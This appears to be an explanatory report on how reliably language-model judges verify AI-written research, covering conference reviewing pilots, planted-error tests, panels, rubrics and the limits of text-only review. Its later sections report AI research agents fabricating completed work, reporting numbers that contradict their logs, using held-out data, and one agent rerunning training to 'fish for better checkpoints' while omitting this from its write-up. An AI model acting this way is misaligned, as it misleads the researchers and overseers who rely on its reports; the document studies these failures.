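# How reliably language models can verify AI-generated research, and whether panels of judges or detailed rubrics help

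## How language models are used to check research

A language-model judge is a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, that is used to assess a piece of work. Developers use them to grade chatbot answers because human grading is slow and expensive. Researchers now also use them to assess scientific papers, including papers that another AI system wrote from start to finish.

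AI-generated papers have become cheap and quick to produce. The survey *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes one system, The AI Scientist, that wrote complete papers for about $15 each, and another, FARS, that wrote 100 papers in 228 hours. Human reviewers cannot keep up with that rate for long, so it matters in practice whether models can check the work. Here, "generator" means the system that produced the research and "judge" means the model that assesses it.

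### What goes in, what comes out, and where

A judge receives at least the paper and a prompt, which contains written instructions for assessing it. Many set-ups add a rubric, which is a list of criteria, called items, that the judge checks one by one. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) defines the judge's configuration as the model, the prompt and the rubric together. Grouping them makes sense because the same model may return a different verdict under a different prompt.

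A judge's output can be a score, a label, a ranking, a preference between candidates or a written rationale, according to the definition in *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026). Research reviews usually combine several of these. In *PaperClaw* (2026), a single judge rates anonymised papers from 1 to 10 on novelty, soundness, experimental rigor and clarity, and adds an overall score. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes the reviewer inside The AI Scientist, which writes five reviews and then a meta-review that ends in "accept" or "reject". For simpler tasks, a judge can compare an answer with a reference solution. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends this format for factual questions, but new research has no reference solution.

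Language models are used to check research most visibly at conferences. At AAAI-26, a large AI conference, all 22,977 papers in full review received one AI review, labelled as such, alongside the human reviews. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AI reviews listed strengths and weaknesses but gave no score or recommendation. The machine-learning conference NeurIPS designed a 2026 experiment that randomly assigns human reviewers to work without a language model, with open-ended help from one, or with guided help. NeurIPS also offered authors AI feedback that reviewers never see. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) reports a survey at ICML 2026 in which 22.5% of the reviewers who were banned from using language models said they had used one anyway.

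Benchmarks for research agents, AI systems that plan and run studies themselves, also need a grader. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave nine agents 15 open scientific problems and had a model grade the 135 resulting papers against conditions that scientists had set. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) uses a judge to grade a model's attempts during training, when a grading mistake could reinforce bad behavior.

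Research agents also check their own drafts. In *ScientistTwo* (2026), a simulated reviewer scores the draft, and a score below a threshold, such as 8 out of 10, triggers more experiments and a revision. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), agents are prompted to send each draft to five reviewer subagents and repeat the cycle until a round finds no major issues. Both systems stop work once the draft passes review, so lenient reviewers end it too early.

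A finding from one of these settings may not hold in another. Conference studies mostly examine papers written by people, and AI-written research may fail in different ways. Of the 135 AI-written papers that Lee and colleagues collected, 114 failed an integrity check, most often because the paper claimed work that was never done or reported numbers that contradicted the records.

### Verification and quality rating

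Verifying a research output means establishing whether its claims are true and whether the reported work took place. Rating its quality is a different task, which involves judging how original, clear and worthy of acceptance it seems. Review forms tend to mix the two. For example, a judge can give a soundness score of 7 out of 10, which looks like a result of verification, without checking any of the output's numbers.

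Human scores have the same weakness. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (You, Cao and Gurevych, 2026) argues that a reviewer's score should not be treated as ground truth, because reviewers have little time and rely on signals that are easy to see. A judge could therefore match human scores closely without verifying anything. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) inspected AI-written papers by hand and focused on integrity rather than novelty, because a reported number either matches the results file or does not, while people can reasonably disagree about what is new.

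How a language model can check a claim depends a lot on the kind of claim. Suppose an AI system has written a paper about averaging the predictions of several neural networks, and the paper contains a derivation, an accuracy figure and a statement about earlier work.

The derivation concerns k networks. Each network's prediction error has variance σ², and the errors of any two networks have correlation ρ. According to the paper, the error of the average then has variance

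σ² (1 + (k − 1)ρ) / k

A judge can verify this formula from the text alone, if its own algebra is right. The variance of the sum is kσ² from the individual errors plus k(k − 1)ρσ² from the pairs, and dividing by k² gives the formula. The variance of the average falls to σ²/k when ρ = 0 and stays at σ² when ρ = 1, as it should, because averaging identical errors doesn't reduce them. Showing that real networks satisfy the assumptions requires evidence from outside the text.

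The reported accuracy is 91.4% on 2,000 test images for an average of five networks, against 88.9% for one network. A reader can check these figures for inconsistencies. With 2,000 images, the accuracy of a single run must be a multiple of 0.05%, so a reported 91.43% for one run would be an error. The reader can also compare the abstract with the table, and can calculate that the sampling error is about 0.6 percentage points, well below the 2.5-point gap. An invented number could pass all these checks. Someone has to inspect the logs and code, or rerun the experiment, to establish that it took place and produced 91.4%. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) describes a rubric whose items a judge marks as pass, fail or undetermined, including one on whether reported values trace to recorded outputs. A judge that has only the paper should mark that item "undetermined" for the 91.4% figure.

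The statement about earlier work is that a cited paper found little gain beyond five networks. The formula makes this plausible, because with ρ = 0.5, five networks reduce the variance to 0.6σ², and no number of networks can reduce it below 0.5σ². But the formula cannot show that the cited paper exists or that it contains the finding. A model may recall the paper from its training data, but that recall may be wrong. Checking the citation therefore requires finding the paper and reading it. Human reviewers also miss false citations. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) documents 100 AI-invented citations in papers that NeurIPS accepted in 2025.

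A text-only judge receives only the written output, without code, data, logs, search or cited papers. A tool-using judge can also run code, open data and logs, or retrieve sources. Tool-using judges vary widely, and what they can check depends on which tools they have. The AAAI-26 system had a Python interpreter and web search, which help with checking the derivation and the citation. But it worked from the submitted paper without the experiment's logs, so it could not have checked the 91.4%. The judge that Lee and colleagues used had the code and the execution logs. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), the reviewer re-runs the study and searches for prior work.

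*Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) ranks checks by how hard they are to pass with a wrong result. Proof assistants, which are programs that accept a proof only if every step follows formally, rank highest. Executable tests come next, source checks rank lower, and a model's own judgment ranks last. A verdict based only on the text is a model's own judgment, so it ranks last for all three claims in the example, although the judge does have all the evidence for the derivation.

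### What a generator and a judge can share

An opinion is worth less when judge and generator tend to go wrong in the same places. They can share four things:

- The same model. In the benchmark by Lee and colleagues, GPT-6-Astra wrote some of the papers and graded all of them.
- The same model family or training data. The judge may be a sibling from the same company, or one of the two may have learned from the other's output. *Preference Leakage* (2025) treats these as separate degrees of relatedness. Ding and colleagues note that a reviewer usually comes from the generator's own family.
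- The same conversation. If the review takes place in the session where the generator did its work, the judge also has the instructions, the reasoning and any earlier verdicts. The term for this is shared context. *NanoResearch* (2026) tries to limit it by denying its review agent the stored memory and skills that the earlier stages used.
- The same supplied material, such as notes, evidence and summaries of the literature. The reviewer in *EviGraph* (2026) audits only the writing, and its prompt tells it to treat the supplied literature and evidence as authoritative.

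The last of these can mislead the judge even when it is an unrelated model in a fresh session. If the generator's notes describe the cited paper on averaging incorrectly, a judge that relies on them will rate the false statement as well supported.

An AI reviewer may share both a model and a conversation with the AI researcher, and designers can remove either one separately. Starting a fresh session with the same model removes the shared conversation. Using another company's model removes the shared model, but the reviewer still sees the conversation if it receives the full session log. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* removes both by using an OpenAI model as the researcher and an Anthropic model as the reviewer in a separate workspace, although the reviewer still works from the researcher's records.

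Self-preference and style bias are easy to confuse. A judge shows self-preference when it rates its own model's output higher than the quality warrants. It shows style bias when its verdict shifts with wording, length, polish or layout while the substance stays the same. A judge that gives higher ratings to the style it writes in will therefore appear to show self-preference.

### Counting hits and false alarms

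The detection rate is the share of real errors that a judge reports. The false-positive rate is how often it reports an error where there is none. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of flawed cases the judge gets right and the share of sound cases it gets right. As an example, a hypothetical set of 100 papers has 20 that contain a serious error and 80 that are sound.

| Judge | Flawed papers flagged (of 20) | Sound papers flagged (of 80) | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Plain accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
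|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18 | 40 | 90% | 50% | 58% | 70% |
| B | 10 | 4 | 50% | 5% | 86% | 72.5% |
| C, which flags nothing | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 80% | 50% |

C scores fairly well on plain accuracy because most of the papers are sound, but its balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as a coin toss. A and B have similar balanced accuracy, although they would be useful for different jobs. A misses few flawed papers, but 40 of its 58 flags are false alarms. B misses half the flawed papers, but most of its flags are correct.

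A detection rate alone is therefore weak evidence that a judge is reliable, since a judge that flags every paper scores 100%. Real judges can miss many flaws and still raise many false alarms. *Major Revision, Minor Accountability* (Hamroun, 2026) reports that four models recommended major revision or rejection in 75.6% of their reviews of articles from leading journals, and that the same models caught between 17.0% and 60.5% of planted flaws. The first figure is only a rough guide to false alarms, because published articles can be flawed too. Researchers commonly plant errors so that they know what a judge should find. *Beyond Imitation* (Clanuwat, 2026) uses this method to score review systems on the contradictions they find instead of their resemblance to human reviews.

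Studies also define false positives differently. Some count them per paper and others per criticism, and a long review can report one real error alongside ten spurious ones. For Yamada and colleagues, a false positive is a paper that the judge accepts but human reviewers rejected, so a high rate suggests that the judge is lenient, whereas in the table above it suggests that the judge is too critical.

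Repeatability is how often the same judge gives the same verdict on the same output. Validity is how closely its verdicts track what they are meant to measure, which here is the soundness of the research. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) gives the example of a judge that always picks whichever answer comes first, which would be perfectly repeatable even though its verdicts would carry no information about quality. Many studies that compare a judge's verdicts with human ones use chance-corrected agreement, which discounts the matches that two raters would reach by chance.

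### Three views and what divides them

One view is that language models already review research as well as people do. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) goes further and calls AI reviews better than those of well-paid experts "by every measure we could construct". A second view is that a paper's text cannot show whether the research is sound. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) points out that a reviewer with only the manuscript could not tell if the AI that wrote it had made up a whole set of experiments. A third view is that panels (several judges whose verdicts or criticisms are combined) and detailed rubrics can make model judges dependable, even if a single overall verdict is not.

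The first two views differ on whether a judge's verdict should match human reviewers' verdicts or the truth about the work, and on how many of the errors that matter leave any sign in the text. A problem for both is that a judge may favour its own model's work, or become lenient in a conversation where it has seen the work being done.

How much a panel helps depends on whether its judges make different mistakes. If their errors are correlated, the panel carries only as much information as a smaller number of fully independent judges, called the effective number of judges. *Second Opinions or Echoes* (Mueller, 2026) found that eight model reviewers scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers. A rubric that lists small items to check may bring the verdict closer to the truth, or may only make the judge more consistent when it repeats the evaluation.

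## The view that model judges already review research as well as people do

People who hold this view compare models with peer review as it exists. King and Worthington, two Harvard researchers, write that human reviewers disagree with each other, miss major errors, give unhelpful feedback and cause long delays. A model could improve on that without catching every flaw. King and Worthington had expected AI reviews to do better in some areas and worse in others, but the AI reviews did better in all of them, by wide margins. Models are also fast and cheap. Biswas and colleagues produced all the AI reviews for AAAI-26 in less than a day, for under $1 per paper.

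### Matching conference decisions

The earliest support for the view came from The AI Scientist, a system that writes papers and has a built-in reviewer. Its developers wanted to score generated papers in bulk, so they first tested the reviewer on papers written by people. The first version, described in *The AI Scientist* (2024), ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o and combined five reviews per paper, five rounds of self-reflection and one example review. On 500 papers submitted to ICLR 2022, a machine-learning conference, 70% of its decisions matched the conference's. The human benchmark was 73%, from an experiment at NeurIPS 2021 in which the organisers sent about a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees and compared the decisions.

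The version that Yamada and colleagues published in *Nature* in March 2026 runs on o4-mini, a later OpenAI model. The prompt tells the model to act as a researcher reviewing for a prestigious venue and includes both the paper and the NeurIPS reviewer guidelines. For the final meta-review, the model acts as area chair, the senior reviewer who weighs the reports. It is given only the manuscript's PDF, so it is a text-only judge.

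Yamada and colleagues tested it on 1,000 ICLR papers from 2017 to 2024, whose decisions o4-mini might have seen in training, and on papers from 2025, which o4-mini could not have seen. The last two columns below are calculated from their published error rates.

| Whose decisions | Balanced accuracy | Plain accuracy | Accepted papers it also accepted | Rejected papers it also rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
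| One NeurIPS committee, against the other | 66% | 73% | 48% | 83% |
| AI reviewer, 2017–2024 papers | 69% | 65% | 83% | 55% |
| AI reviewer, 2025 papers | 66% | 63% | 83% | 48% |

The AI reviewer matches a human committee on balanced accuracy, but on the 2025 papers its rates of wrongly accepting and wrongly rejecting papers were the reverse of the committee's. The committee was strict, while the AI reviewer accepted about half of the papers that ICLR had rejected. Conferences reject papers for many reasons besides unsoundness, but a reviewer this lenient is still poorly suited to stopping bad AI-generated research.

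Yamada and colleagues also report that the AI reviewer scored 0.62 and 0.67 on F1, against 0.49 for the human benchmark. F1 combines the share of accepted papers that a reviewer finds with the share of its acceptances that are right. It tends to be higher when more of the papers are acceptable. ICLR had accepted 44% of the 2025 papers in the test, so a reviewer that accepted everything would have scored 0.61. The published error rates imply an acceptance rate of about 26% in the NeurIPS experiment, where accepting everything would have scored about 0.41. The gap between those two scores is as large as the AI reviewer's lead. Yamada and colleagues say the comparison "is not exact", because the two conferences received different papers.

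### Which review readers prefer

King and Worthington compared the written reviews instead of the decisions. They took the human reviews from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts to review faculty members' drafts before they go to a journal. The experts read the whole anonymised manuscript and write at least one and a half to two pages. Of 74 authors who answered a survey, 65 rated their review's quality high or very high. King directs the institute that runs rapidPeer, so he had no obvious reason to make its reviews look bad. The study covered 124 manuscripts and 134 human reviews, as ten manuscripts had two.

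Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the rival reviews in two conditions. In the text-only condition, it received the manuscript and the same guidelines as the human reviewers, but no tools. In the other, it had a purpose-written prompt and web search, and ran an average of 12.4 searches per review.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then judged each pair of reviews in both orders, and a review won only if it came out ahead both times (Dolan, *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*, 2026). The AI review won 132 pairs and the human review won none. The other two pairs had no consistent winner, although one figure in the paper appears to show 134 wins out of 134 (EconoTimes, *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons*, 2026). Three former journal editors each judged ten pairs without knowing that a model had written one of the reviews, and they chose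 the AI review in 26 of 30 judgments.

The biologist Heng Li objected to both kinds of judge. Of the model judge, Li (2026), in *Is AI review better than human review?*, repeats a criticism he credits to other researchers, that using ChatGPT to judge Claude's reviews proves little because "AIs think alike". King and Worthington had anticipated part of this by choosing a judge from a different company and having the human reviews rewritten in the AI's style. Turner (2026), in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*, reports that the AI reviews kept their advantage. The AI reviews also kept it among reviews of similar length. These checks address wording and length, but they can't rule out that both models favor the same kinds of criticism, such as long lists of methodological points, because rewriting a review doesn't change which points it makes.

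The editors' judgments are better evidence against the charge that models favour models. Li objects that the editors had not read the papers closely, and EconoTimes reports that they had not read the manuscripts at all. Someone who reads only the reviews can see which is clearer and more thorough, but not which is right about the paper. GPT-5.5 also based its overall ranking on the reviews alone. When King and Worthington later gave it the full manuscripts, it still preferred the AI review in at least 132 of the 134 pairs, but no human judge repeated that check.

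*Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review* (Erz, 2026) collects further objections from other critics. They say that nearly all the papers were quantitative, a language model drew up the dimensions for comparing the reviews, and the editors were probably judging outside their own fields. Erz still thinks models are excellent at reviewing papers and uses them on his own drafts.

In the AAAI-26 pilot, authors, reviewers and senior committee members returned 5,834 questionnaires, each rating one review on nine criteria from −2 to 2. AI reviews scored higher than human reviews on six criteria, with the largest leads in identifying technical errors (0.67 points) and raising points the respondent had not considered (0.61). They did worse on overemphasising minor issues (by 0.38), making technical errors of their own (0.22) and giving wrong or unhelpful suggestions (0.11). Just under 54% of respondents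 found the AI reviews useful, and 20% did not.

People chose whether to answer, and they knew which review was the AI's. The pooled averages also compare different groups of raters. Authors supplied about 65% of the ratings of human reviews but only 29% of the ratings of AI reviews, and they may resent a human reviewer who has just recommended rejection, whereas the AI reviews made no recommendation. Authors did prefer the AI reviews more strongly than committee members did. Of the committee members, 47% agreed that the AI review had found concerns a human would have had difficulty catching, 49% agreed that it had overlooked points a human would likely have caught, and only 14% said it had changed their view of the paper.

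By contrast, when Lemberger and colleagues (2026) surveyed researchers who had compared AI reviews with human peer review, the researchers overwhelmingly preferred AI as a tool for checking a manuscript before submission, not as a replacement for reviewers. According to Li, they rated the human reviews higher on everything except clarity and politeness. Li concedes that authors may favour whichever review gives them less work. He adds that journals usually make authors answer reviews point by point, but AAAI-26 did not require this for the AI review, which may have made authors like it more.

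King and Worthington cite two other comparisons from 2026 that also disagree. In one, human reviewers of 119 *BMJ Open* articles raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. In the other, two editors of a cardiology journal rated AI reviews of 40 manuscripts above human reviews on five of seven criteria, without knowing which were which. People therefore do prefer AI reviews in some settings, but the preference varies with the model, the raters and what the authors must do with the review.

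### Whether the criticisms are right

For checking research, the most useful part of King and Worthington's study is its audit of the reviews' claims. An assessment counted as incorrect if the manuscript provided evidence against it. EconoTimes reports that 57 of 1,039 assessments (5.5%) were incorrect in the AI reviews, compared with 152 of 956 (15.9%) in the human ones. The audited AI reviews came from the text-only condition. This is good evidence that a model can describe and criticise a paper without misreading it. It doesn't show how many of the paper's errors the model missed, because a review can make only correct remarks and still overlook a fatal flaw.

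In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 expert scientists rate 2,960 criticisms one at a time, which took 469 hours. The criticisms covered 82 papers, most of them from *Nature Communications*. The human criticisms came from the journals' published reviews, and the AI criticisms came from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, which reviewed the same pre-review manuscripts. The models could open supplementary files, run commands and search the web, with the publishers' sites blocked. They could also inspect source code for 74% of the papers.

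The scientists, who worked in each paper's subfield, rated the criticisms in three steps:

- Correctness: whether the problem really exists in the paper and the reviewer states it clearly.
- Significance, for correct criticisms only: 0 for a point better left out, 1 for a marginal one such as a typo, and 2 for one that would meaningfully improve the paper.
- Evidence, for correct criticisms that scored at least 1: whether the reviewer gives enough support for the point.

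The composite is the share of criticisms that are correct, score 2 for significance and have sufficient evidence. After rating a paper's criticisms, the scientists named its best and worst human reviewers.

| Reviewer | Correct | Mean significance (0–2) | Sufficient evidence | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |
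| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |

GPT-5.2 scores significantly higher than the top-rated human on the composite (p = 0.009), while the other two models do not differ significantly from that reviewer. This comparison is demanding because the top-rated human is whichever reviewer the expert rated highest on each paper. All three models beat the lowest-rated human on the composite by at least 14 percentage points.

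On correctness, however, all three models did worse than the top-rated human. About 14% of GPT-5.2's criticisms were wrong or unclear, compared with about 8% of the human's. The composite score obscures this because the models scored so much higher than the human on significance. Two experts rating the same criticism agreed on its significance 60% of the time, compared with 86% for correctness and 88% for evidence. A verifier has to be right about whether an error exists, so correctness matters more here than the composite score.

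Kim and colleagues limited each AI review to five criticisms, while human reviews had no limit and averaged 8.8. They regard the cap as a stricter bar for the AI reviewers, but it may also have helped the AI reviewers, since a human who adds small corrections to a report lowers their own average. GPT-5.2 had the better average, but the top-rated humans made about twice as many criticisms that met the full standard (544 to 259, with papers that two experts rated counting twice). Asked about whole reviews, the experts said GPT-5.2 matched or beat the top-rated human in 49% of cases, and each of the other two models did so in about 30%.

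Differences between the studies may explain why the models made fewer false claims than people in King and Worthington's audit but more than the best people in Kim and colleagues' study. The audit looked for claims that the manuscript contradicts, while Kim and colleagues' experts could draw on their knowledge of the field and also marked down unclear criticisms. Claude Opus 4.8 is also newer than the three models that Kim and colleagues tested, and rapidPeer's reviewers were not picked out afterwards as the best on each paper.

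Kim and colleagues sorted the experts' comments into 16 recurring weaknesses of the AI reviewers. The most common was unfamiliarity with a field's norms. For example, GPT-5.2 criticized a particle physics paper for not providing enough for outsiders to reproduce the analysis. That was true, but the expert explained that CERN keeps such material internal and does not expect authors to publish it. The second most common weakness was making excessive demands, and the third was claiming that something was missing when the paper contained it. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote that an air-quality study had not corrected a known bias in climate models, although the paper devoted an equation and several lines to that correction. Kim and colleagues attribute such mistakes to the models losing track of material across many files. Experts also found the reviews vague or wordy, and said the three models repeated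 one another.

The experts praised the models most often for statistical and methodological rigour, in 45 of 132 favourable comments. Another 28 comments praised the models for inspecting the submitted code, and one expert wrote that they rarely check code themselves because it takes so long. Kim and colleagues conclude that AI reviewers should complement human reviewers rather than replace them, which is a weaker claim than King and Worthington's.

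### Finding planted errors

Biswas and colleagues tested directly whether the AAAI-26 system finds errors. The system runs on GPT-5 and reviews a paper in five stages, which cover the story (the problem, the claimed gap in earlier work and the main argument), presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. Each stage builds on the results of the earlier ones, and some can use Python or web search. The system then drafts a review, criticises the draft against the paper and revises it. It reads the paper both as a PDF and as converted text, because it misread equations and tables in early tests with the PDF alone.

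For the test, a model planted 783 errors, one at a time, in 120 papers that AAAI had accepted the year before. A second model call checked whether the review named the planted error and quoted the altered passage. Two people checked a sample of 40 of these verdicts and agreed with all but one.

The full system found 63.9% of the errors, and a single prompt with no stages found 42.9%. The system did best on correctness errors, such as a faulty equation or algorithm, finding 76.4% against the single prompt's 61.1%. It did worst on significance errors, finding 44.8% against the single prompt's 26.0%. The significance stage had found 53.2% of those errors, so the system dropped some of them when it compiled the final review.

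This is solid evidence that the design of a reviewing system matters a great deal. It is weaker evidence that models match people, because no human reviewed the altered papers. Biswas and colleagues also give no false-positive rate, so the system may have raised many unfounded complaints. Some of the planted errors were trivial. Two people inspected 35 of them, agreed that 22 deserved a mention in a review and 9 did not, and disagreed about the other 4. Correctness errors were most often judged worth reporting, at 6 of 7. Li accepts that AI is good at spotting errors but thinks planted-error tests have little in common with ordinary reviewing in the life sciences.

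### From human-written papers to AI-generated research

Some of the best results for this view come from judges with tools. In Kim and colleagues' study, judges were praised for inspecting code, and the AAAI-26 system could test calculations in Python. A text-only judge could not have done either. For text-only judges, the support comes from the AI Scientist reviewer, which is lenient, and from King and Worthington's no-tools condition, where a model wrote accurate and well-liked comments.

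The papers in all these comparisons were also mainly written by people. Yamada and colleagues then used their reviewer on papers by The AI Scientist. It gave higher scores to papers written by newer models, which they took as a sign that the research was improving. That conclusion assumes that a reviewer tested on human-written papers works equally well on AI-written ones. They did not test this separately.

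The team submitted three hand-picked AI-written papers to human reviewers at an ICLR 2025 workshop that accepted 70% of submissions. One scored above the acceptance threshold and two fell short. The team's own researchers judged that none was good enough for the main conference. They list incorrect implementations of the main idea and inaccurate citations among the system's common failures, and a reviewer that sees only the text can't check for either. Reporting work that was never done was among the most common integrity failures in the AI-written papers that Lee and colleagues collected, but none of the studies that support this view measured whether a reviewer would notice that a reported experiment had never been run.

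## The view that a paper's text cannot show whether the research is sound

People who hold this view would not expect any reviewer to notice from the paper alone that nobody had run the experiment it describes. Their argument has three steps.

1. Someone who ran an experiment and someone who invented it can describe it in identical words.
2. A text-only judge has only those words, so it must give identical texts the same verdict, apart from chance variation between runs.
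3. It therefore cannot tell the honest paper from the invented one, however capable it is.

The example paper on averaging neural networks reports an accuracy of 91.4%. One AI agent could get that figure by training the five networks, and another could make it up without training any. If the two papers match word for word, a judge that sees only the text flags each with the same probability p. Its detection rate on the invented paper and its false-positive rate on the honest one are then both p, so its balanced accuracy is (p + (1 − p))/2, which is 50% whatever p is. A better model or a longer prompt doesn't change this, because neither adds evidence about what the agent did.

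### How far the argument reaches

The argument is valid, but its conclusion applies only to papers with identical text. Fabricated results often leave traces, such as an impossible accuracy score or a table that does not match the abstract.

Suppose that 60% of invented papers contain a slip that no honest paper contains, and that the other 40% read just like honest ones. The best possible text-only judge would catch the 60% without a false alarm, for a balanced accuracy of 80%. In general, balanced accuracy cannot exceed (1 + D)/2, where D is the total variation distance between the texts of honest and invented papers. D runs from 0 (both groups read the same) to 1 (no text could belong to both), and is 0.6 in this example. The argument therefore sets a ceiling on accuracy, which is higher when generated papers contain more such slips. Real judges fall below the ceiling because they also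 miss many errors that show in the text.

Generators that proofread their papers can further limit what a text-only judge can detect. In the benchmark by Lee and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 drafted a paper that described 27 features, but a table in the appendix listed only 17. A text-only judge could have caught the mismatch, but the agent noticed it while rereading the draft and completed the table. This repair was honest, but the same proofreading would also remove inconsistencies from a paper about an invented experiment.

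The first step of the argument also fails for some kinds of claim. Two identical copies of a complete proof are either both valid or both invalid, because everything needed to check the proof is in the text. Identical papers also can't differ in whether their conclusions follow from the reported results. But "we trained five networks" can be true when one agent writes it and false when another does, and most empirical papers depend on such statements.

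*BadScientist* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) found that model reviewers accepted many wholly fabricated papers, often after raising concerns about their integrity. Favourable reviews of agent-written papers are therefore hard to interpret when the reviewers see only the text. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, AI reviewers that read only the papers judged five of them favourable or borderline for a workshop, but they would have reached the same verdicts on the same text if no experiments had been run.

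### What code and logs revealed in 135 AI-written papers

The main evidence on AI-generated research is *Into the Unknown*, a benchmark by Lee and colleagues. Ten scientists, nearly all current or former staff of US Department of Energy laboratories, supplied 15 open problems in fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science. For each problem, a scientist started from one of their own papers, proposed a follow-up that, as far as they knew, nobody had published, and listed the conditions a successful paper would have to meet. Claude Opus 5 turned these into a task description and two rubrics, which the scientists corrected with 112 edits. About half the problems are exploratory, such as finding how much hardware noise an algorithm can tolerate, so the agent has to work out which experiment would answer the question.

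Nine agents attempted all 15 problems. They received the original paper, its code and data, and every condition in advance, including a rule that each number in the paper must trace to a log entry. They had internet access and no time limit. Each agent handed in a paper, its code and its execution logs.

GPT-6-Astra graded every submission four times, using the code and logs. An item on a rubric passed only if at least three of the four gradings passed it. A submission had to meet three conditions:

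- Integrity: the work contains no fabrication and no claims that the records fail to support.
- Completeness: the agent supplied the required files and records.
- Sufficiency: the work reaches the standard that the scientist set.

None of the 135 submissions met all three criteria. One was complete, none was sufficient, and 21, all from three agents, passed the integrity check. The last three columns below show how many submissions had each of the most common integrity failures, and a submission can appear in more than one column.

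| Agent | Passed integrity check (of 15) | Integrity items passed | Paper and code disagree | Numbers contradict records | False claims of completed work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra | 11 | 97.8% | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 6 | 88.7% | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 90.4% | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 66.5% | 15 | 13 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 65.3% | 15 | 12 | 9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0 | 64.7% | 13 | 13 | 9 |
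| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 59.5% | 12 | 14 | 11 |
| Kimi-K3 | 0 | 57.4% | 14 | 14 | 12 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 54.4% | 11 | 11 | 11 |

A submission fails if it fails a single item, but this strict standard doesn't explain most of the failures. When Lee and colleagues required only 90% of the integrity items, GPT-6-Astra passed on 13 problems and GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 on 9 each, while the other six agents still passed on none. GPT-6-Astra was also the judge, which may partly explain its lead.

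The failures fall into seven overlapping categories.

| Integrity failure | Submissions | Where a judge would find it |
|---|---|---|
| Paper and code disagree | 90 | Code |
| Reported numbers contradict the records | 85 | Logs |
| False claims of completed work | 68 | Logs and code |
| Held-out data (kept back for the final test) used in development | 23 | Logs and code |
| Misleading comparisons or conclusions | 21 | Partly the text |
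| Misreported baseline results | 15 | Logs or the original paper |
| Hard-coded results presented as computed | 2 | Code |

The last column is inferred from the category definitions. Lee and colleagues did not give the same papers to a text-only judge, so it's unclear how many also contained a mistake that a reader could have caught from the text alone. Still, the three largest categories are all defined by a conflict between the paper and something outside it.

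The agents' working records can reveal errors that a paper's text would not. Claude Fable 5 timed its new method for simulating atoms against an established one and noted that the new method was 1.6 times faster, at 190 microseconds per atom per step against 305. But it had run the new method on eight processor threads and the established one on a single thread. When it timed both on one thread, the advantage shrank to about 8% (275.5 microseconds against 296.6). The agent corrected this itself, but if it hadn't, the claim "1.6 times faster" would have looked like any other result.

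In another run, GLM-5.3 had to compute the variance inflation factor, which measures how much the predictors in a regression overlap. It checked off the correct formula, 1/(1 − R²), but its code computed 1/R². With an R² of 0.9, the code gives 1.1 instead of 10. A reader who saw the formula in a paper would have no reason to suspect the numbers.

An agent can also claim work it never did without intending to deceive. Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of functions at two settings, but its launch script included those families at only one setting. The agent then built its completion check from the script's list instead of the plan, so the check showed 41 of 41 runs complete even though four planned runs had never started.

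These results depend on verdicts from a model that made some errors itself. GPT-6-Astra graded a sample of 52 submissions four times each, and its integrity verdict was the same all four times for 86.5% of them. An audit of one Claude Fable 5 submission contradicted the judge's finding that some test configurations were missing. Scientists later assessed the goals, weaknesses and quality of some of the papers and largely agreed with the rubrics on the goals, but nobody asked them whether the logs supported the papers. The exact count of 114 failures is therefore uncertain, but only a very large error rate would change the overall conclusion about the six agents that had no passing submissions.

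### Write-ups that mislead by omission

A write-up can mislead without containing a false sentence. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a better technique for post-training, the stage that refines a language model after its initial training. Epoch AI compared the results with SDPO, a technique that humans had recently invented and neither model had seen. After an adjustment for slower training, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of SDPO's gain. Claude Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

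The write-ups gave a better impression of the research than the transcripts did. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs, which gave random variation more chances to make a weak method look good. If accuracy varies between identical runs with a standard deviation of 0.6 percentage points, the best of ten runs of the same method will beat the average by about 0.9 points. In its transcript, Claude Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and GPT-5.6 Sol's did not mention them.

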